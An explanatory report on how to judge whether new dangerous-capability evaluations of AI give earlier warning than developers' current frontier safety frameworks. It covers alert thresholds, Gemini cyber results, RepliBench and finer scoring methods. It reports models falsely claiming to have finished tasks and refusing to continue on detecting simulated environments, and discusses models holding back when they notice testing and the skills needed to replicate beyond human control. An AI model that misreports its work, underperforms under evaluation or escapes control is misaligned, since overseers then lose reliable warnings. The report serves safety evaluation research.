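# Judging whether a new AI evaluation gives earlier warning of dangerous capabilities than the current standard

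## What counts as early warning of a dangerous AI capability?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a company's network. Developers of the most capable models run these tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Because safeguards take time to build, developers also want tests that turn positive before the capability arrives. Researchers who propose a new evaluation often claim that it does this sooner than the tests already in use, and checking that claim requires knowing which dates to compare.

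### What the tests measure

Hardly any evaluation measures the harm itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) points out that no one can ethically test whether an amateur with an AI model can build a bioweapon. Testers can instead use a proxy, a task that stands in for the dangerous one, such as checking whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. Cyber tests can come closer to the real activity. For example, CyberSecEval 2 (2024) tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

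A model that can do the work of AI researchers is a less direct worry, but it could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's published rules for testing its models and acting on the results, sets one of its levels at the point where a model can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost. A test for that level would give the model machine-learning problems and the tools to work on them, then score what it produces. Google may also use information about how much AI has sped up its own research, since it considers outsiders unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than an AI company does.

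That reasoning depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to get the most out of a model through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. Scores can vary greatly with elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2 when the benchmark came out. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. The figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

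A score also means little without a critical threshold, the capability level at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a capability threshold, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, notes that most developers' policies compare evaluation results with one. To get warning before a model reaches the critical threshold, a developer can set an alert threshold, a lower score that the model should reach first. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) calls the alert threshold a "yellow line" and the critical threshold a "red line".

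Comparisons rely mainly on three more terms. The alarm is the first time an evaluation's result crosses its alert threshold. The target event is the dated event that the warning should precede, such as the first model to reach the critical threshold or the first real attack that a model made possible. Lead time is the date of the target event minus the date of the alarm, so it is negative if the alarm comes after the event.

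### Present, absent, approaching

One and the same set of tasks can do three different jobs, and they call for very different evidence.

It is easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. If a model exploits a security flaw in a test, later failures don't change the fact that it was able to. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much. Success on a test still may not carry over to the real world, where tasks don't come from a standard set.

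Showing that a capability is absent is much harder, and researchers disagree about whether failed tests are good evidence of it. Shah and colleagues describe an inability safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, with its failure on proxy tasks as evidence. Barnett and Thiergart answer that such failure is weak evidence because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited everything a model can do. They cite the jump from 5% to 100% as an example. The two sides partly agree, since Shah and colleagues concede that no clear boundary marks how much elicitation is enough. Where the danger is human misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers need only be better at elicitation than the attackers, which they consider possible in principle, though they doubt that current evaluations achieve it. The remaining dispute is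 mostly about models acting on their own, which might use abilities that no tester elicited.

The third job is showing that a capability is approaching, and only this is early warning. Unlike the others, it involves a claim about a model that does not exist yet. Testers usually look for a precursor, which is a simpler capability or an internal change that they expect to appear before the dangerous capability. For example, passing a test of basic programming shows only that a model can do basic programming. The result is a warning about a more dangerous capability only if that capability tends to follow, after a delay long enough to be useful. A developer who sees no precursor and continues training is assuming that the precursor is really absent and that the dangerous capability cannot appear without it.

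A test's name does not reliably show whether it warns of a dangerous capability in advance or detects one the model already has. Google uses the term "early warning evaluations" for tests that measure how near a model is to a critical threshold, and its glossary also describes them as the most direct evidence of whether a model has already reached it. A test can serve both purposes, but a good record of detecting capabilities that models already have does not by itself show that it can warn of them in advance.

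### Three ways the warning can turn out

Barnett and Thiergart describe a scenario in which a developer relies on precursors, testing a model at intervals as it grows more capable. After each test that finds no precursor, the developer treats the next increase in capability as safe.

Developers intend to detect the precursor with a test and put safeguards in place before the dangerous capability emerges. The whole method assumes that a measurable precursor exists and appears well before the dangerous capability. It also requires testers to elicit the precursor adequately. If a model has the simpler skill but doesn't show it in testing, it will pass the alert threshold unnoticed, and the warning will come late or not at all.

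In another scenario the precursor does come first, but the gap between it and the dangerous capability is shorter than the interval between tests, so one test finds neither and the next finds both. Early warning therefore depends on the gap being wide enough, and testing frequent enough, for at least one test to fall inside it with time to spare. Barnett and Thiergart add that better algorithms, or improvements made after training, can carry a model across the gap without any increase in the computing power used for training. The GPT-4 Turbo result shows how far a score can move between tests without a new model.

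In the remaining scenario, the dangerous capability appears without the expected precursor, so there is no warning period. The assumption that the precursor is necessary was wrong. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a companion paper, argues that developers should have to state and defend such assumptions. It accepts that some orderings are plausible. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But it argues that nobody can currently justify the assumption rigorously in general. The precursor and the dangerous capability might also share a cause that produces both at once.

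Simultaneous arrival is hard to distinguish from a short gap, because in either case one test can find neither capability and the next can find both. More frequent testing would detect one capability before the other if there were a short gap, but not if they arrived together. A developer who finds both at once therefore cannot tell from the results alone whether testing more often would have helped.

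There is some evidence, on a very small scale, that the intended scenario can occur. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, Howe (2026) studied the ability to continue a random sequence that has already appeared once in the text, which is far simpler than any capability developers list as dangerous. Its known precursor is an internal component that attends to the previous token (a word or piece of a word). Howe examined checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive points in training, in seven series from three publicly available model families. The precursor appeared before the capability in all seven. Howe then tested the same rule with an artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and trained ten small models in which the capability could not form. The precursor still appeared in all ten, giving a false alarm each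 time. Barnett and Thiergart's scenarios don't include this outcome. A precursor that always appears before the capability, when the capability forms, may therefore still be a poor basis for warning. For bioweapons or cyberattack, nobody has a precursor that is comparably well understood.

### Earlier than what?

The claim that a new evaluation gives earlier warning than the current standard cannot be true or false until four things are specified.

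One baseline is the standard test, including how its testers elicit the model. A new evaluation run with elaborate scaffolding will easily give earlier warning than an old one run without any, but the scaffolding may account for the entire difference.

The threshold matters just as much, since anyone can make a test give earlier warning by lowering the score that counts as positive. Written definitions are often loose enough to allow this. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm with a bioweapon, and note how much work it takes to define "meaningfully" and decide which weapons are in scope. Two careful teams could derive different threshold scores from that definition, and so get warnings on different dates.

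Whether an alarm counts as early warning also depends on which event it is measured against. An alarm in March is early for an attack in December but late for a model that reached the critical threshold in February. If the new evaluation and the current standard have both raised an alarm for the same event, the event's date doesn't affect the gap between the alarms, but it does determine whether either alarm came before the event.

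The testing schedule is the easiest of the four to overlook, so here is an invented example of its effect. Suppose a developer's models improve steadily and the target event falls on 1 December. The standard test would give a positive result on any day from 10 March onward, and the new test would do so from 10 April onward, so the standard test is more sensitive by a month. In the table, only the days on which the developer runs each test vary.

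| Testing days | Standard test's alarm | New test's alarm | Which looks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both every day | 10 March | 10 April | Standard, by one month |
| Both on 1 January, 1 April, 1 July and 1 October | 1 April | 1 July | Standard, by three months |
| Both on 1 March, 1 June and 1 September | 1 June | 1 June | Neither |
| Standard on 1 March, 1 June and 1 September; new on the first of every month | 1 June | 1 May | New, by one month |

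The last row is the troublesome one, and it is plausible. A new automated test may be cheap enough to run monthly, while a standard that relies on human volunteers is not. The extra month of warning is real, and a developer might reasonably pay for it, but it comes from the testing schedule. If the developer had also run the standard test monthly, it would have given a warning on 1 April, before the new test did.

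Cancer researchers know a version of this problem as evaluation-time bias. Many trials measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient dies or a scan shows that the tumour has grown. *Impact of the timing of tumor assessments on median progression-free survival* (Samaille, Moreau Bachelard and colleagues, 2021) covers 97 trials and includes only the patients who received no active cancer drug. For each month later that the first scan was scheduled, median progression-free survival was 2.22 months longer on average. Some of that difference may exist because slower-growing cancers get later scans, since within lung trials and within gastrointestinal trials it was close to one month per month of delay, about what late detection alone would produce. The paper recommends keeping the timing of scans the same on both sides of a comparison, and this advice applies to AI evaluations with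 little change.

AI developers do not test at regular intervals. Google carries out its full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model and repeats it for later versions only if they have changed enough to matter, so the date of an alarm depends partly on when models are released.

The schedule can also make the date of the event uncertain. Haslam, Gill and Prasad (2021) observe in *The frequency of assessment of progression in randomized oncology clinical trials* that doctors in cancer trials often detect progression at a follow-up appointment rather than when it occurs. The same is true of any target event that only a test can reveal, such as a model reaching its critical threshold. In the Pythia models, one of the families that Howe examined, the copying ability was missing after 1.07 billion tokens of training and fully formed at the next saved checkpoint, at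 about 2.1 billion. The ability appeared somewhere in between, so any lead time counted back from it is uncertain by up to about 1 billion tokens.

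## What do developers' safety frameworks use as early warning today?

A new evaluation has to improve on what developers already do, which at the largest companies is to follow a published procedure called a frontier safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of the Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It adds that cyber thresholds can be difficult to set and evaluate. Google's framework is the best one to examine because it has explicit alert thresholds and Google has published results against them for several models in a row.

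### Google's procedure

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. It was the third frontier AI company to adopt such a framework, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm. It defines each critical threshold, or Critical Capability Level, as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause such harm in one of those ways. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the level when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The definition contains no number, so someone has to judge whether a set of test results meets it.

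The next step is deciding when to test. Google runs a lighter check on later versions of a model, typically after a round of further training, to see whether they need the full assessment again. The check uses the model's size, origins and general benchmark scores, and may include cut-down versions of the dangerous capability evaluations. It therefore determines whether many of the dangerous capability evaluations are run at all, and it could miss a dangerous skill that grew without much change in the general benchmark scores.

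In the full assessment, Google gives the model scaffolding and extra computation, aiming to measure both the bare model and what people are likely to build with it. It then compares the findings with an alert threshold. The threshold need not be a test score, since Google may also draw on expert opinion and other information. Its defining purpose is to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so where it should be set depends on how fast models improve and how often Google tests them.

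When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's experts, with outside help if needed, estimate how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Most plans focus on mitigations, such as protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, or limiting misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by monitoring accounts. But if the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold.

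This option is reasonable, because an alarm that comes far too early is of little use. But it makes the current standard hard to define. Suppose Google's evaluation raises an alarm in March and a new evaluation raises one in May. Google then decides that the March alarm was premature and sets a higher threshold, which its models cross in July. The new evaluation's alarm came two months after the original standard's and two months before the revised one's. A fair comparison has to use the threshold that was in force before anyone saw either result.

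Google can also lower the threshold or test more often if the pace of progress suggests that the safety buffer has become too small. The framework has no formula for either adjustment.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical levels. Google defines them by a model's potential to do "significant" harm, as opposed to the "severe" harm involved at a critical level. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Another covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own situation. There is no tracked level for cyber. Google also uses its early warning evaluations to measure how near a model is to the tracked levels, but it defines alert thresholds only for the critical ones.

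The stealth level used to rank higher. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists an almost identically worded level, Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, as a critical level on an exploratory basis. Five months later, it was a tracked level. A researcher who measures lead time relative to "the first model to reach a critical level" would therefore have to specify which version of the framework applies.

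### Gemini's cyber alarm

To design its cyber tests, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. It asked specialists what each stage of an attack had cost and estimated how much of the work AI could take over. It then identified four skills attackers need: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. With an outside partner, it developed 50 challenges covering these skills, 12 of which it classes as hard, meaning at the level of an experienced professional. In each challenge, the model has to obtain a "flag", a hidden item that proves it got in. The model can run commands, write Python scripts and search the web. It gets between 10 and 200 attempts, and Google counts the challenge as solved if any of them succeeds.

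The published record for Google's cyber level runs as follows.

| Model | Google's report or card | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
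| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without mitigations, is approaching the critical level |

Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that it could probably have solved both without the shortcut, and counted them. A score of 11 out of 12 leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. Google had expected this and had commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack in several stages. A model might have to scout a network, exploit a flaw, map the systems this exposes and then exploit another flaw. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 from end to end.

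Google treats Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0 out of 13 as confirmation that the model was below the critical level. The score is fairly strong evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks unaided, subject to the usual doubts about whether testing elicited its full ability. It is much less useful as a measure of how close the model was to the critical level, because a model scores 0 whether it fails at the first stage of every challenge or only at the last. Readers could tell those two cases apart if Google had reported how many stages the model completed.

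Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a further increase in cyber capability but still places the model below the critical level. Google tested the model more than usual because earlier models had already crossed the alert threshold. Google also tested it in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation for reasoning. The model did considerably worse in this mode after accounting for the cost of that computation, and its results did not suggest higher capability even with large amounts of computation.

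In the same card, Google explains the reasoning for the safety buffer. If a model has not reached the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. Once a model has crossed the alert threshold, Google can no longer assume this and has to show that each new model is still below the critical level. So since 2025, Google has mostly used its cyber evaluations to show that a capability is absent, rather than to give early warning.

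The findings on Gemini 4 Argon are harder to interpret. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In it, Google describes a "significant step up in capability" and says it cannot rule out that the unmitigated model is "approaching" the critical levels for cyber and for biological information, as well as the tracked level for stealth. This is weaker than "cannot rule out being at the CCL", a designation Google explained in November 2025 for models that might already have reached a critical level. Taken literally, "approaching" adds little about cyber to what the alert threshold had indicated since 2025. Yet Google added mitigations in response, and thezvi takes the finding to mean that the model may have crossed important thresholds, but complains that the report's table of them is confusing.

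This record does not show how much lead time the buffer gives. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is dated 1 August 2025, so the alarm came at least about 14 months before the Argon report. But Google has not said that any model reached the critical level, so there is no event to count back from. Google also changed its method between the two dates. Version 3.0 of the framework, in September 2025, put more weight on expected real-world harm and less on capability in isolation. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the alarm in biology and chemistry that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered.

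According to thezvi, Argon recognises much more often than its predecessors that it is being tested, and it is unclear how much this affects the results. This affects how far anyone can trust an absence of alarms, because a model that held back whenever it noticed a test would delay the alarm. Google's report has a section on this possibility in its chemical and biological assessment.

### How long does a safety buffer last?

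The calculation needs only the position of the alert threshold, the speed of progress and the interval between tests. Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months and that the alert threshold is a fraction *f* of the critical threshold. A model at the alert threshold has log₂(1/*f*) doublings to go, so the buffer lasts

*d* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

If the alert threshold is a quarter of the critical threshold, two doublings remain. With capability doubling every four months, that makes eight months.

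The developer may not get all eight months, because it learns that a model has crossed the alert threshold only at the next test. In the worst case, the model crosses just after a test. If tests are six months apart, the developer then has two months left when it finds out. If capability doubles every seven months instead, the buffer lasts 14 months and the worst case leaves eight. Both doubling times are close to published estimates of how long it takes for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete to double.

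The table adds two complications: safeguards take time to put in place (here, an invented three months), and testers may elicit only half of what the model can do.

| Alert at a quarter of the critical level, tests every six months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Length of buffer | 8 months | 14 months |
| Worst-case lead time | 2 months | 8 months |
| Worst-case usable warning, if safeguards take 3 months | −1 month | 5 months |
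| Worst-case lead time, if testers elicit half the capability | −2 months | 1 month |

In the last row, the model shows only half its ability, so it is already at half the critical level when it reaches the alert score. That leaves one doubling before the critical level instead of two. If progress is fast, the model can reach the critical level two months before the alarm.

The formula can also be used to find how low an alert threshold must be. Google's assumption about the next regular test holds only if the buffer lasts at least as long as the interval between tests. With tests every six months, the alert threshold can be at most about 35% of the critical threshold if capability doubles every four months, or 55% if it doubles every seven. Allowing three more months for safeguards lowers those limits to 21% and 41%. Google's glossary describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier"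 than the critical levels. If that meant 90% of the critical level, a four-month doubling time would give a buffer of about 18 days. Google doesn't express its thresholds as fractions of the critical level, so outsiders can't check whether they are low enough.

All of these figures depend on measuring capability on a scale where "a quarter of the critical level" is meaningful. The length of the tasks a model can complete is such a scale, but the number of challenges it solves is not. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges, nearly double its predecessors' 6, and no model can double that score again on the same set. The alert and critical thresholds must also lie on the same scale, but Google's cyber alert came from tests of separate skills, while the critical level concerns harm from real attacks.

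Another assumption is that progress is smooth. If a new training method quadruples capability at once, a model can go from just below the alert threshold to just below the critical one, and a slightly larger jump would take it past both. Google says it also tests when it detects a significant jump in capability. This would reveal the problem quickly, but the months of warning would already be lost.

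The calculation also depends on regular testing of the developer's most capable model. Google said in February 2026 that it tests on a fixed schedule as well as after large jumps, but the April framework gives no interval in months. It also lets Google skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the responsible body accepts the remaining risk. If six months is only the typical gap between assessments, the worst case is worse than the table shows.

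### Anthropic's compute buffer

Anthropic once had a rule that didn't depend on guessing how fast capability doubles. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) expressed the buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic undertook to test after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer. In the worst case, a model would be just below the alert threshold at one test and would next be tested at four times the compute. The dangerous capability was not expected until six times, so Anthropic could still multiply effective compute by 1.5 before the expected point of danger.

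This works only for capability gained by training on more compute, not for gains like GPT-4 Turbo's under Project Naptime, so Anthropic also promised to test every three months. The policy's second version, in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month rule with one that requires testing once six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and other elicitation have accumulated. By the arithmetic above, the longer interval could shorten the warning for capability gained this way by up to three months. But testers with more time may elicit more of what the model can do, and the table shows that weak elicitation can shorten the warning even more.

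Version 3.0, published in February 2026, rebuilt the policy around Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the risks from its models and the protections against them, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for improving those protections. A Risk Report can use evidence that no single score captures, but it is harder to compare with a new evaluation than the old rule was. Researchers could use the old rule to work out roughly when Anthropic would next have to test and what result would count as an alarm.

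thezvi sees the same move towards overall judgement at all the leading companies. In his view this approach works if a company has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules, and fails completely if its leaders only want to look safe. He adds that the companies' practical decisions have so far seemed reasonable to him. There is a difficulty for comparison even if every judgement is sound. If experts decide after looking at all the results, nobody can calculate what they would have decided three months earlier from the results available then.

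### OpenAI's levels and indicators

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. High can serve as a warning of Critical, since a model should normally reach High first. But OpenAI did not place High at a set distance from Critical or match the gap to its testing schedule, as an alert threshold would require.

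OpenAI sometimes assigns a level as a precaution, without waiting for proof. When it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. This brings the safeguards forward, which is the practical purpose of early warning, but it complicates any measurement of lead time. A precautionary designation is dated to when OpenAI could no longer rule the capability out, and the model may reach the High level much later or never. An evaluation that raised its alarm a month after the designation could therefore still be early for the capability itself.

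OpenAI defines the Critical level for AI self-improvement by what it calls a leading indicator and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The lagging indicator is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months.

The objection to both indicators is that they come too late. A superhuman research scientist is already the capability a developer would want to be warned about, so observing one leaves no time to prepare. The other indicator comes even later, because a developer that waited three months to confirm a sustained pace of four weeks per generation would have gone through about three generations of models by then. OpenAI's lower High level partly answers the objection. A model reaches that level when its effect is like giving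 every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That level comes earlier, but whether it is early enough depends on how quickly such assistants turn into independent researchers.

Google has a similar problem with its threshold for accelerating AI research, which applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress already well above its historical rate. For earlier warning, Google uses RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that each take a person several hours. Google argues that a model with low scores is unlikely to be speeding up the field, because these tasks are only a narrow part of what AI researchers do.

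Average scores are now above the human expert level. On a scale where a human expert's solution scores 1, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. On one task, Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. The average was still below the alert threshold, and the card does not give the score that would reach it. The Gemini 4 Argon report adds an assessment of Google's own research, which found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. Such evidence is closer than any benchmark to the event Google cares about, but for that reason it is likely to arrive later.

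### Yellow lines and forecasts

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), written with the consultancy Concordia AI, uses the yellow and red lines from *Towards AI-45° Law*. Developers can release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. Between the lines, they need stronger safeguards and controlled release. Beyond the red line, they should suspend development or release. The yellow line therefore serves as early warning of the red line and also triggers safeguards of its own, two functions that Google separates.

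In a July 2025 technical report, the laboratory applied the scheme to a range of recent models. None had crossed a red line, or the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. A warning that most current models set off can still justify safeguards, but it gives little indication of which model will reach the red line first, or when.

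The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to define tiers of risk and to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability improvements after the assessment and for testers' failure to elicit everything a model can do, which are two of the main reasons a margin runs out early. The code does not set the margin's size, so two companies could both comply while getting very different amounts of warning.

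Signatories also agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Unlike an alert threshold, which indicates only that a critical level may be near, this forecast includes dates that anyone who can see it can later compare with what happened. It is also a demanding baseline for a new evaluation. If a company already expects to reach the next tier in the spring, an alarm in January adds information only if it changes that expectation.

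## How can an evaluation detect a capability sooner?

A new evaluation can give earlier warning than these baselines only if it measures something that changes before the usual test scores do. Researchers have tried five approaches: testing the component skills of a threat, scoring more finely, eliciting stronger performance from today's models, extending a trend, and looking inside the model. Extending a trend gives a calendar date. Component tests and most internal signals give only a flag, meaning that the capability may be coming but the date is unknown. Finer scoring and stronger elicitation usually give a flag too, but they can sometimes predict how large a model must be, or how much computing power its training must use, before the capability appears. A developer that knows its own training plans can turn that prediction into a date.

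### Testing the parts of a threat

A harmful act usually takes several skills, and a model is unlikely to acquire them all at once. Tests of the separate skills should therefore turn positive before a test of the whole act does. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, proposes one version of this approach but does not test it experimentally. Developers would look for "but for" skills, without which a model could not carry out the act, rank them by how close they are to the dangerous capability, and report each one as soon as they found it.

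*RepliBench* applies a similar idea. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built this benchmark to track autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes copies of itself that can spread across the internet. AISI adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from an outcome to whatever would have to happen first. It concluded that a model would need to be able to get hold of its own weights, install itself on new computers, obtain money or computing power, and keep its access without coming back under human control. The *RepliBench* paper divides these four abilities into 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in total.

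The best model in AISI's first round, given ten attempts per task, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 families, or in 9 counting only the hardest variants. Every model failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity document. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

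Whether that rise triggers a warning depends on how testers combine results from the parts. A warning set to trigger when average success passes 50% would have done so by summer 2025. One that requires a model to do every part reliably would not have triggered by then, because even the best models still struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep their access. Since the full act requires every skill, the average can rise for years while one missing skill still prevents the act. A warning based on the average therefore comes early, but the developer can't tell from it how much time remains.

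AISI cautions that if models cannot do all the tasks, they probably cannot replicate, but success on every task would not guarantee that they could, because in the real world a model would have to carry out the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI saw that models can do one step and still struggle with the whole task when it tested them on designing plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. Models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

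The breakdown can also delay the warning by including a skill that the model doesn't need. For example, a model that cannot fake an identity document might get a human accomplice to pass the check instead. This is an example of Barnett and Thiergart's objection to precursors. Models can also hide a skill they have. During AISI's tests, some claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

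Evaluators can also choose the simpler tasks by their track record instead of by reasoning about the threat. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for small tasks whose scores correlate strongly with abilities that appear later. This method does not require a correct theory of the threat, but it does require past cases in which the later ability appeared, and most dangerous capabilities have few or none.

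### Scoring more finely

Google's result of 0 out of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro illustrates the problem that finer scoring addresses. Suppose a task has ten steps and one failure ends the attempt. A model with an 80% chance of success at each step completes the task 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all ten | Chance of at least one completion in ten attempts | Average steps completed before a failure |
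|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 6% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 25% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 68% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 99% | 5.9 |

As a model's success rate on each step rises from 50% to 70%, a tester who runs the whole task ten times at any point along the way will most likely record ten failures. Scoring each step would show the improvement throughout.

In this example, each column can be calculated from any other, so step scores contain no information that completions lack. If testers could measure both exactly, an alert threshold of 80% per step and one of 10.7% for completions would trigger an alarm on the same day. The step score's advantage is that testers need far fewer attempts to measure it well. If a new evaluation with step scores gives earlier warning than an old one that counts completions, and the difference is larger than this advantage explains, the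 old threshold is probably too high.

The example also assumes that all the steps are equally hard. A model that succeeds 99% of the time at nine steps and 1% of the time at the tenth has an average step score of 89%. That is higher than the average for a model that scores 80% on every step, but the first model completes the task less than 1% of the time, so testers should report the scores for individual steps as well as the average. In "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, AISI gives partial credit, so two models that both fail to finish can get very different scores.

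Finer scoring also bears on an older argument about whether AI capabilities appear suddenly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes a well-known case from early language models, three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that jumps like this come from the choice of metric, because a test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for a nearly correct one. If the sum is treated as three equally difficult digits, the same scores correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Much of the apparent jump disappears, and some of what remains reflects the lack of any model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

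Other researchers dispute how much this explanation covers. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored models on two standard question-answering benchmarks by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and still found sudden improvement, so a finer score would have given no early warning there. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues raise the further difficulty that a smooth substitute metric doesn't show when the success rate people care about will rise.

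Hu and colleagues therefore kept the ordinary pass-or-fail test and measured very small success rates. In their method, PassUntil, a model attempts a problem again and again until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The number of successes divided by the number of attempts is the estimated success rate. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models that would score zero on a normal test. For many tasks the rate followed the formula

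success rate = exp(−*c* × *N*^(−*α*)),

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and *α* are constants for the task.

Two models are enough to work out both constants. Suppose one model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a model four times its size succeeds once in 1,000. The formula then predicts a success rate of 1.6% after another fourfold increase in size and 8% after one more. Testing each of the first two models 100 times would probably have produced no successes. Hu and colleagues used their smaller models to predict how well the largest would write code, and report an error of 0.05%.

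Some tasks did not fit the formula. Their success rates rose smoothly but faster and faster, so a forecast from small models would have predicted the capability later than it appeared. Hu and colleagues suggest that several internal circuits (groups of components that together perform a computation) may produce the same ability and become active at different model sizes. The method also does not work for multiple-choice questions, where correct random guesses hide tiny success rates.

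Cost is a bigger obstacle for dangerous capabilities. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 100,000 attempts at a single task would cost about $1 million. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that could reduce the number of attempts needed. It spends more of the attempts on the hardest problems and uses a better statistical model of how difficulty varies. For the same amount of sampling, it predicts success over many attempts more accurately than earlier methods, but the paper tests it only on mathematics and programming problems.

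*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) also tested how far ahead such forecasts hold, by forecasting the success rate of the model with the most training compute in a set from models with less. On the benchmark used, forecasts were useful if the models they were based on had at least about a hundredth of the target model's training compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. A hundredfold increase in compute is a long way to forecast ahead, but such a forecast isn't possible when the available models never succeed.

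### Getting more out of today's models

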